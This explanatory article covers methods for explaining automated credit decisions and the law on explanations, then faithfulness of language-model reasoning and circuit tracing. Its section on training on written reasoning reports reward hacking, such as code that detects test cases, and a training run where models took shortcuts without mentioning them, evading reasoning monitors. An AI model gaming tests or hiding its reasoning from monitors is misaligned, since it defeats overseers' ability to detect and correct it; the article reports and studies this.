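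- Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that the explanation picks out. The less the output falls, the better the explanation.
- Comprehensiveness removes those inputs and keeps the rest. The more the output falls, the better the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model has a baseline of −2.9 and adds 2.4 if utilisation was high in either of the last two months and 1.0 for late payments. An applicant with high utilisation in both months and late payments scores 0.5. One explanation cites this month's utilisation and another cites the late payments. Keeping only this month's utilisation lowers the score by 1.0, while keeping only the late payments lowers it by 2.4, so utilisation is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing this month's utilisation changes nothing, because last month's still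 triggers the same penalty, while removing the late payments lowers the score by 1.0, so late payments are the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both valid measures. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims about the model. A lender that tells an applicant "this alone was nearly enough to refuse you" should test sufficiency, and one that says "without this you would have scored better" should test comprehensiveness.

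### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) take a more practical approach in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If attributions describe how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from them.

The lender's analyst would start with the Shapley values of many past borrowers. For each input, the analyst sorts the borrowers by that input's value into up to 20 groups and averages the input's Shapley values in each group, which produces a curve. To predict a new applicant's score, the analyst reads one number off each curve and adds these numbers to a baseline. Only the baseline is adjusted to improve the match, so a good result has to come from the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer did this for four types of learned model on 13 datasets. They compared the reconstructed predictions with the models'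 own on new cases using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the model's average output.

SHAP reached 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Partial dependence, an older method that plots the model's average output against one input at a time, reached 0.702. When the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.416, so the original curves contained real information. LIME scored low partly because its coefficients are systematically too small, and rescaling its curves raised its score to 0.762. SHAP's lead over partial dependence depended on correlated inputs. On artificial data with independent inputs, SHAP did very slightly worse than partial dependence.

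The reconstructions were also good at predicting the real outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Learned models (average of four) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

This is the best evidence here that attributions can capture much of what a learned model does. It doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern one explanation at a time and models that can behave in any way. Selbæk and Hammer combined the explanations of many cases, and their models were trained in the ordinary way on ordinary data.

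The reconstruction loses the interactions between inputs. In the lender's model, two late payments have a share of 1.78 for the refused applicant but 1.0 for someone who is otherwise average. With a single curve, both people must get the same share, somewhere between those two values.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results give some reason to doubt Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, since a lender could keep the learned model's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. But the table also supports Rudin. An additive model fitted directly to the data predicted slightly better than the SHAP reconstruction, and its curves are faithful because they are the model itself. None of the 13 datasets covers loans. Selbæk and Hammer left out a credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no, and different kinds of curve are impossible to tell apart on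 such columns.

They also tested the measures of faithfulness by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each measure rated the intact version better. The most reliable was faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of inputs and checks whether the output falls most when the removed shares are largest. It rated the intact version better 98% of the time, and the reconstruction test did so 97% of the time. Infidelity distinguished intact explanations from those with added noise fairly well, but it rated explanations with shuffled values better than intact ones in about two-thirds of cases. Two other common measures, complexity and sparseness, reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and both rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time. A lender that used either of these two to choose its explanation method would tend to pick one that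 gives applicants short, clear reasons that are incorrect.

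## Reasons, counterfactuals and the legal right to an explanation

A lender's refusal letter usually gives a few short reasons, such as "too many late payments", rather than a table of Shapley values. It may also describe a change that would have led to approval. European and American law both entitle the applicant to some explanation. How useful that explanation is depends on whether the applicant wants to qualify next time or believes the refusal was a mistake.

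### Reason codes

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit or to tell the applicant how to get them. A lender can't just say that the score was too low or that the application failed its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a regression or a set of boosted trees made the decision.

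The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders therefore give each input in a scorecard a reason code, a number with a standard phrase attached, and send the applicant the phrases for the inputs that hurt the score most. The commentary allows lenders to find these inputs by comparing the applicant's points on each input with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed.

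Suppose the applicants who only just passed have, on average, card utilisation of 35%, 1.4 late payments and one year in the job. Their average score in the lender's regression is −1.42, slightly below the cut-off of −1.39. The table shows, in log-odds, how much worse the refused applicant does than this average on each input.

| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
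|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| Card utilisation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Years in job | 0.4 | 0 |

The main reason is late payments in the first column and card utilisation in the second. The lender may use either, but the second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what separated them from approval. The commentary also lets a lender name an input without explaining how it counted, so the lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying whether one year was too short or too long.

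A learned model has no points to compare. The lender can rank the inputs by their Shapley values, or reset each input to the average in turn and see how far the score falls. Both methods rank late payments first, utilisation second and time in the job third, but neither shows that the model would have approved this applicant with only one of the two main problems. The combination caused the refusal, and a letter that lists the two problems as separate reasons omits this.

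The main reason in the letter can also depend on how someone decides to group related columns. If three columns describe the card balance and have shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while late payments have a share of 1.0, late payments come first when each column is ranked separately. If the lender adds up the three balance columns before ranking, the balance comes first with 1.5.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars on complex algorithms in 2022 and 2023. In them, the bureau stated that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and can't pick a phrase from the bureau's sample form unless it is the real reason. The circulars explain how the bureau reads the law, and the bureau can withdraw them. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies to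 boosted trees even without the circulars.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. In the lender's regression, the refused applicant's default probability falls from 47.5% to 18.2% with no late payments, and to 19.8% with card utilisation of 15%. Either change alone would have brought the applicant under the 20% cut-off.

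In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed finding such changes by optimisation. Their method searches for a set of altered inputs, x′, that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that target, and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The distance d adds up the changes in the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies among borrowers. Without this division, a change of 20 percentage points in utilisation would count as ten times as large as a change of two late payments.

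Suppose the typical variation is 20 points for utilisation, one late payment, and two years in the job, and the target score is −1.4. Moving one unit of distance then lowers the score by 0.7 through late payments, 0.4 through utilisation and 0.2 through time in the job, so the search changes only late payments. With λ at 1, it stops too early, at a default probability of 33.5%. Raising λ to 10 brings the probability to 20.9%, and raising it to 100 brings it to 19.9%, with 1.85 fewer late payments. The lender rounds this up to two because late payments come in whole numbers.

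| Change | Distance | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 2.0 | 18.2% |
| One late payment and 50% utilisation | 2.5 | 19.8% |
| 15% utilisation | 3.25 | 19.8% |
| 14 years in the job | 6.5 | 19.8% |

This order depends on the scale, so the "closest" counterfactual is partly the lender's choice. If utilisation typically varied by 40 points instead of 20, cutting it to 15% would have a distance of only 1.6 and would become the nearest change. Wachter and co-authors measured variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of borrowers from the median borrower. For late payments this would probably be zero, because most borrowers have none, and the lender would have to choose another measure.

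For a regression or a neural network, the search for a counterfactual can follow the slope of the output. The output of boosted trees changes in steps and is flat in between, so the search has no slope to follow. Most methods now search by trial and error, for instance with evolutionary algorithms (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). The result can vary from run to run. For this reason, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives DiCE, a widely used counterfactual tool, the lowest possible stability rating. Two applicants with identical records could receive different advice, although the lender can confirm that each piece of advice is true with one run of the model.

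### Advice that an applicant can use

When an applicant learns how to get a better decision in future, researchers call this recourse. The nearest change in the table doesn't help, because the applicant can't undo two late payments, and waiting 13 years is impractical. The applicant can cut utilisation, which on a card with a $5,000 limit means reducing the debt from $4,000 to $750.

The lender can exclude inputs that nobody can change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of age, since a rejected job applicant cannot use the news that being three years younger would have secured an interview. But excluding fixed inputs isn't enough, because a counterfactual describes an end result and not the steps towards it, and those steps may change other inputs. If paying off the card takes a year, the credit applicant will have two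 years in the job by the end, and utilisation of 20% will be low enough. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job to pay it off faster, the years in the job go back to zero and utilisation has to fall to 10%.

Huang and Grote describe a proposal by other researchers to search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of inputs. This requires a model of how the inputs affect one another, which the lender can't get from its regression coefficients.

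An applicant may also reverse the decision without becoming more likely to repay. If the card company raised the limit to about $26,700, a debt of $4,000 would be 15% of the limit, and the regression would approve the loan even though the applicant still owed the same amount. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore define recourse as advice that changes both the decision and the outcome, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. Advice based on the lender's model can guarantee only the decision, and only until the lender retrains the model or moves the cut-off.

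Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the lender has to choose which to send. The easiest change differs from person to person, so the lender could send several and let the applicant pick. A lender that sends only one may choose the one that suits its own interests, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, as cited by Huang and Grote, call "explanation hacking". A letter about late payments could be true and still distract from an input the lender would rather not discuss.

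### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions in some cases, including when a contract requires them or the person has agreed. The person can then ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

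The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but isn't binding. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation existed, until a dispute over a phone contract reached the EU's highest court.

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling in 2022.

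In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

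A lender that sent an applicant its 300 trees would clearly fail this test. Sending only the regression equation would probably fail too, since few applicants can work with log-odds. A sentence such as "we compared your card use, late payments and time in your job with those of past borrowers, and your two late payments counted most" is much closer to what the court described. But the sentence has to be accurate, and for a learned model that depends on the attribution used to identify which factors counted most.

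The Austrian case also raised the question of how the customer could check what the agency told her, since the score she received contradicted the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had recommended that she receive her data, the formula, the value the agency assigned to her on each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. Such a list could reveal other people's data and the agency's trade secrets.

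A company that claims the information includes a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An Austrian rule generally denied access when this would reveal a trade secret, but datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the rule is unlawful under EU law.

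Credit agencies also used to argue that they only produce a score and someone else makes the decision. The court rejected this defence in December 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing the score counts as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. An applicant therefore still has someone to ask for an explanation when a bank nearly always follows an outside score.

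If a loan officer really weighs the score along with other evidence, the decision may still fall outside Article 22. Two newer laws apply more broadly. One, the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also give their view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

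Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't include Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that Article 86 is formally in force but doesn't help a refused borrower until then.

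The original date for credit assessment was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that date, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

None of these laws prescribes an explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues interpret Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable and short, but not complete, and rate ten methods against these requirements. SHAP scores highest, with 0.80 out of 1, followed by a rule-based method called Anchors with 0.68. The researchers based these scores on expert judgment, revising a first draft from ChatGPT, and did not measure how the methods performed. They gave SHAP full marks for including all the inputs that matter and no others, which is generous because Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP close to random guessing when they used it to predict the effect of small changes.

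### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The Court of Justice assumed that an explanation helps people contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods are poorly suited to this. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change, whereas one who contests it believes they would have repaid the loan and needs evidence that the lender was wrong.

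People often look for such evidence by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, a counterfactual may show that the model would have approved someone almost identical to the rejected applicant, or LIME may show that a higher income lowered the chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake on some case similar to the applicant's.

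A simplified version of their example shows why. A bank rates applicants from 0 to 1, and each applicant's true chance of repaying happens to equal the rating. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance is above 50%. Its faulty model predicts twice the rating for ratings up to 0.5, and a falling chance after that. The model predicts a 40% chance for an applicant rated 0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. The counterfactual is that the bank would have approved a rating of 0.26, for which the model predicts 52%. The applicant objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter, and is right that the model has made a mistake. But the refusal was correct, since the applicant's true chance of repaying is 20%. The mistake is the approval at 0.26, where the true chance is only 26%.

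LIME gives even weaker evidence. For an applicant rated 0.6, it would correctly report that the model's prediction falls as the rating rises, when the prediction should rise too. The model also predicts 80% when the true figure is 60%, but the decision is right because both are above 50%.

The same limit applies to Anchors, which looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar people. An applicant may find that the model wrongly treats two late payments as enough for refusal, but other facts about the applicant may still justify the refusal. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so proof of a mistake about similar applicants justifies examining the decision more closely but not reversing it.

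### Three other kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that applicants should instead be able to use three kinds of evidence, starting with predictive multiplicity. If the lender trained 500 equally good models, and 450 refused the applicant while 50 approved, at least 50 models would be wrong whichever decision is correct. A model picked at random from the 500 would therefore have at least a 10% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

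This result helps a refused applicant less than it seems to. The 10% is the chance of error before anyone knows which of the 450 models the lender picked. Once the lender has picked one, its refusal is either right or wrong, and if it is right, the chance of error is zero. Even a 50–50 split between the models shows that the decision was arbitrary, not that it was mistaken. That may be a good reason for a person to review the case, particularly if the lender can't say why it preferred the model it picked.

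Incorrect data is the most straightforward kind. For example, one of the two late payments might belong to someone else with the same name. Removing it lowers the applicant's default probability in the regression to 31%, which is still high enough for a refusal. If the card balance is also out of date and utilisation is really 50%, the probability falls to 19.8% and the lender should approve the loan. The applicant doesn't have to show that the model is bad, because the argument relies on the lender's own model, which the lender can hardly reject. But the applicant needs to see the data the lender used and find out what the model predicts for the corrected data, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend allowing a limited number of "what-if" queries.

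An applicant may have evidence that the model never considered, such as a letter from a bank admitting that its error caused both late payments. A decision that was right given the model's three inputs may therefore be wrong given everything now known. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more evidence does not increase the average number of mistakes made by a decision-maker with perfect probability estimates.

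The theorem is stated for any cut-off, but for a simple count of mistakes it holds in general only at 50%. For example, a lender with a 20% cut-off might have 100 applicants it can't tell apart, ten of whom will default. It approves them all and makes ten mistakes. New evidence then picks out 40 applicants, including all ten who will default. Their default rate is 25%, so the lender refuses them and turns away 30 people who would have repaid, which triples its mistakes. But if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the total cost falls from the equivalent of 40 lost customers to 30, so the lender is still better off with the evidence.

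The theorem also assumes that the lender has the new evidence for everyone, but applicants will send in what helps them and withhold the rest. The lender usually has no data on how often people with such letters repay, so an officer has to judge each letter. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often becomes a negotiation, and leave open how it should work when the two sides' interests conflict.

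They also say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strong for incorrect data, because the Court of Justice treats checking that personal data are correct as one purpose of the right of access. It is fairly strong for new evidence, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. It is weakest for predictive multiplicity, because the court's ruling concerns the procedure that the company "actually applied", which is hard to read as including 499 models that the lender never used.

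### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of counterfactuals, partly because they apply a lower standard. They hold that information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. A counterfactual that reveals a mistake in a case similar to the applicant's may be enough to start a review without justifying a reversal.

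The two papers also consider different grounds for complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful. If a model would have offered someone an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the fault lies in the decision about that person, not in the decision about a neighbouring case. This is true whether or not the model's prediction was accurate, and even if a smaller change to some other input would also have reversed the result.

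This test works only on traits that are inputs to the model. The lender's three inputs don't include race, so changing an applicant's race can't change the decision. If the lender added postcodes, the model could use them as a substitute for race and still pass. Checking several traits also takes many more trials, because a model might reject an applicant when only their race is changed to white or only their sex is changed to male, but accept them when both are changed. With five yes-or-no traits, there are 31 combinations of changes to try.

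A counterfactual is a poor way of finding incorrect data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would discover the error only if the counterfactual happened to include that ratio and gave a threshold she knew she already met. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right, and the two papers agree on this point.

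Counterfactuals can help an applicant decide which new evidence to send. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would have been low if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He has to know about the link between diet, iron and fatigue to make this argument. In the same way, the loan applicant would learn from a counterfactual about late payments that the bank's letter of apology is worth sending.

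Huang and Grote conclude that applicants should be able to ask their own questions instead of receiving one counterfactual chosen by the lender. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, and it makes explanation hacking harder. The number of questions has to be limited, because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. If the lender replied with exact probabilities, four well-chosen questions would be enough to work out all four numbers in its regression. Replying only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less but also tell the applicant less.

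Many applicants wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers who understand the model, the law and earlier disputes, as a doctor asks a patient with unexplained headaches about habits the patient hadn't thought to mention. A case worker could ask the loan applicant whether both late payments were theirs before using up a question on the model.

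## Explaining one output of a large language model

Suppose the refused applicant also writes to the lender: "I missed two payments last spring because my employer closed, but I have had a steady job for a year and have never missed one since." The lender gives this letter to a large language model, tells it to approve or refuse the loan, and the model refuses.

The letter has no columns, but an analyst could still use LIME or Shapley values by treating each of its 26 words as an input that can be removed. This gives about 67 million versions of the letter, many with a different meaning. Without "never", the letter says the applicant has missed another payment, so the share attributed to "never" would measure how the model reacts to something the applicant didn't write.

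The analyst could switch off whole facts instead, but would have to decide where one fact ends and the next begins. The employer's closure excuses the missed payments and also makes the new job more important. The shares depend on whether the analyst counts the closure, the missed payments and the new job as one fact or three, and the next applicant's letter would need a new list of facts. The model's output may also depend on something that no single phrase contains, such as the tone or the lack of any figure for income.

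The output is also harder to define. Boosted trees return one number, whereas a language model generates its answer one token (a word or word-piece) at a time, running the whole network again for each token and usually picking it partly at random. An analyst can ask why "refuse" was more probable than "approve" at one point in the text, but if the model wrote three paragraphs of reasoning first, those paragraphs may already have determined the decision.

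There are two main ways to explain such a decision without a fixed list of inputs. The lender can use the model's own written explanation, or researchers can trace the calculation inside the network.

### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The lender can also ask for a reason afterwards. The chain of thought can affect the decision because the model computes its answer partly from that text, but a later explanation can't. The model produces both by predicting likely words, which doesn't guarantee that either describes the real calculation. For example, it might give "too many late payments" as the reason because that phrase is likely in a refusal, even if something else caused the decision.

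One test of faithfulness uses planted hints. A researcher gives the model the same letter twice, the second time with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the answer changes from "approve" to "refuse", the note probably made the difference, and a faithful account should mention it. The researcher counts how often the model's account does so. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used such hints and found that the models did not always mention the ones that influenced their answers.

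The test works only on models that follow the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models follow hints less and less, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores every planted hint could still give false reasons for its ordinary decisions.

Another test is to change the input. If the model approves the loan after the letter is changed from one year in the job to two, time in the job mattered, and the explanation of the refusal should have included it. Earlier researchers often inserted random words or changed one thing at a time. Random words produce texts that nobody would write, and single changes miss interactions, such as that between late payments and card utilisation in the lender's boosted trees.

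### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff leaving a company, and turned the records into short prose descriptions. A language model answered a yes-or-no question about each description and explained its answer. Another language model, acting as the observer, then predicted the first model's answer for a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

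The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations mislead on average.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations from all 18 helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. Testing the models' written reasoning led to the same conclusion as testing the explanations meant for users.

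However, any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if it does not describe what the model did. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across all five families, the difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that models from other families lack, but the substitutes gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

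The Court of Justice requires that a refused applicant receive an account of the principles "actually applied", but a well-informed guess would also produce most of the measured benefit.

Some explanations made prediction worse. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

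The average gain was 6% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. The misleading explanations therefore didn't mainly conceal bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how poorly models describe their use of relevant facts.

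Randomness causes some of the failures, since nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For one model, Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 78%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 36%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

The applicant's letter is a harder case than these. The descriptions came from tables with a known set of features, and nothing clearly encouraged the models to misreport how they decided, although training can do so.

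### Training on the written reasoning

Developers often train language models by scoring their answers, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might write code that detects the test cases and returns the expected results. If the model's reasoning mentions this plan, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run that also scored the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

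Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common, although someone who counted only the words would have concluded that shortcuts had more than halved. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number discussed in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number taken without being discussed would have risen from 11 to 46.

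This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any production model. But in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

Suppose a lender trains a model on past letters and deducts points whenever the model's reasoning mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the neighbourhood or by using it without mentioning it, and a reviewer who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

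Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In thezvi's reading of the report, the model's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often get past the monitors when it has a reason to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

Developers can also train on the written reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical essay, warns that the damage can spread when developers use one model's reasoning to start training the next. It also notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on written reasoning to assess its models' risks.

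### Tracing the calculation

Researchers can study the network's internal activity instead of relying on the model's words. The network's individual units mix unrelated concepts, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that replaces them with more readable units and maps how those units produced one output. This map is called an attribution graph.

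They begin by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the layers of ordinary hidden units in the language model. (Other layers, called attention layers, move information from one word to another.) The transcoder's units are called features. It has up to 30 million of them for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its training minimises

error in imitating the layers + λ × penalty for active features

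Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at each token. Many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as "inside an acronym".

The researchers then substitute the transcoder for the original layers. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as separate terms and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. The resulting model's output matches the original's exactly, though it may produce that output by a different mechanism.

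With those parts fixed, the total input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The arithmetic is the same as in the lender's regression. If a "missed payment" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.7 towards a "risky borrower" feature, it would contribute 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to that feature. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph, and the arrows lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible next words.

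Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts of the graph that most affect the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the points and explains about four-fifths as much of the model's behaviour. The researchers group and label the remaining features and follow the main paths. They then strengthen or suppress some features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In most of their tests, the output changed at least roughly as predicted.

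In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for producing that word's first letter, and these lead to a feature for producing "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in an acronym that already has its N.

The word "National" has almost no effect in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by changing what the model attends to, which the method holds fixed and so can't explain. For the applicant's letter, a graph could likewise show that information about the missed payments reached the decision, but not why the model used that part of the letter and not the employer's closure.

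Knowledge Atlas, an online summary of the research, reports that about 25% of prompts give a satisfying insight. Each graph is also laborious to read, because it often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows after pruning. Someone who spent one minute on each of 300 points would need five hours for a single prompt, before running any checks.

Since then, building the graphs has become easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making them on models that anyone can download. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training transcoders on a larger scale. Reading the graphs still takes expertise. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that handles images as well as text, but relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph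 Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, propose a way to automate this step.

Researchers have also begun to use the graphs to check a model's own account of its reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds small graphs for individual sentences of the written reasoning and looks for mismatches between each graph and its sentence. A lender could use a check like this to test whether the reason given in a letter matches the model's calculation, provided that the graph is right.

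### Whether looking inside adds anything

If a graph agrees with the model's own explanation, the researcher may have learned nothing new from it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when internal methods help by building models whose rules they already knew. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2, to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten named fields. Each copy learned its own decision tree, which used one to four of the fields.

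Some copies also learned to state their real rule, some learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. An observer, again a language model, saw a copy's decisions on ten cases and had to predict its decisions on others. In some tests, the observer also received either the copy's explanations or the output of one internal method. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

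| What the observer received | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and slopes | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were true, reading them worked best. When they were false or missing, the best internal method was relevance patching, which refines the slopes that measure how the output responds to each input. It added about four or five points. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

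Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal method can add. If I is the information that its output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the observer already has, then

improvement in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

If I is 0.02 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), the improvement is at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, there can be no improvement, however detailed the picture of the network. Examining the network's internals can therefore add little if questioning the model already reveals the rule.

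The better methods helped more with finding the relevant fields than with recovering the whole rule. On copies with no explanation training, relevance patching raised the observer's F1 score for naming the right fields, which penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, from 62% to 78%. But when the rule used four fields, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly, little better than guessing. In the lender example, the observer might learn that late payments mattered, but not how many led to a refusal.

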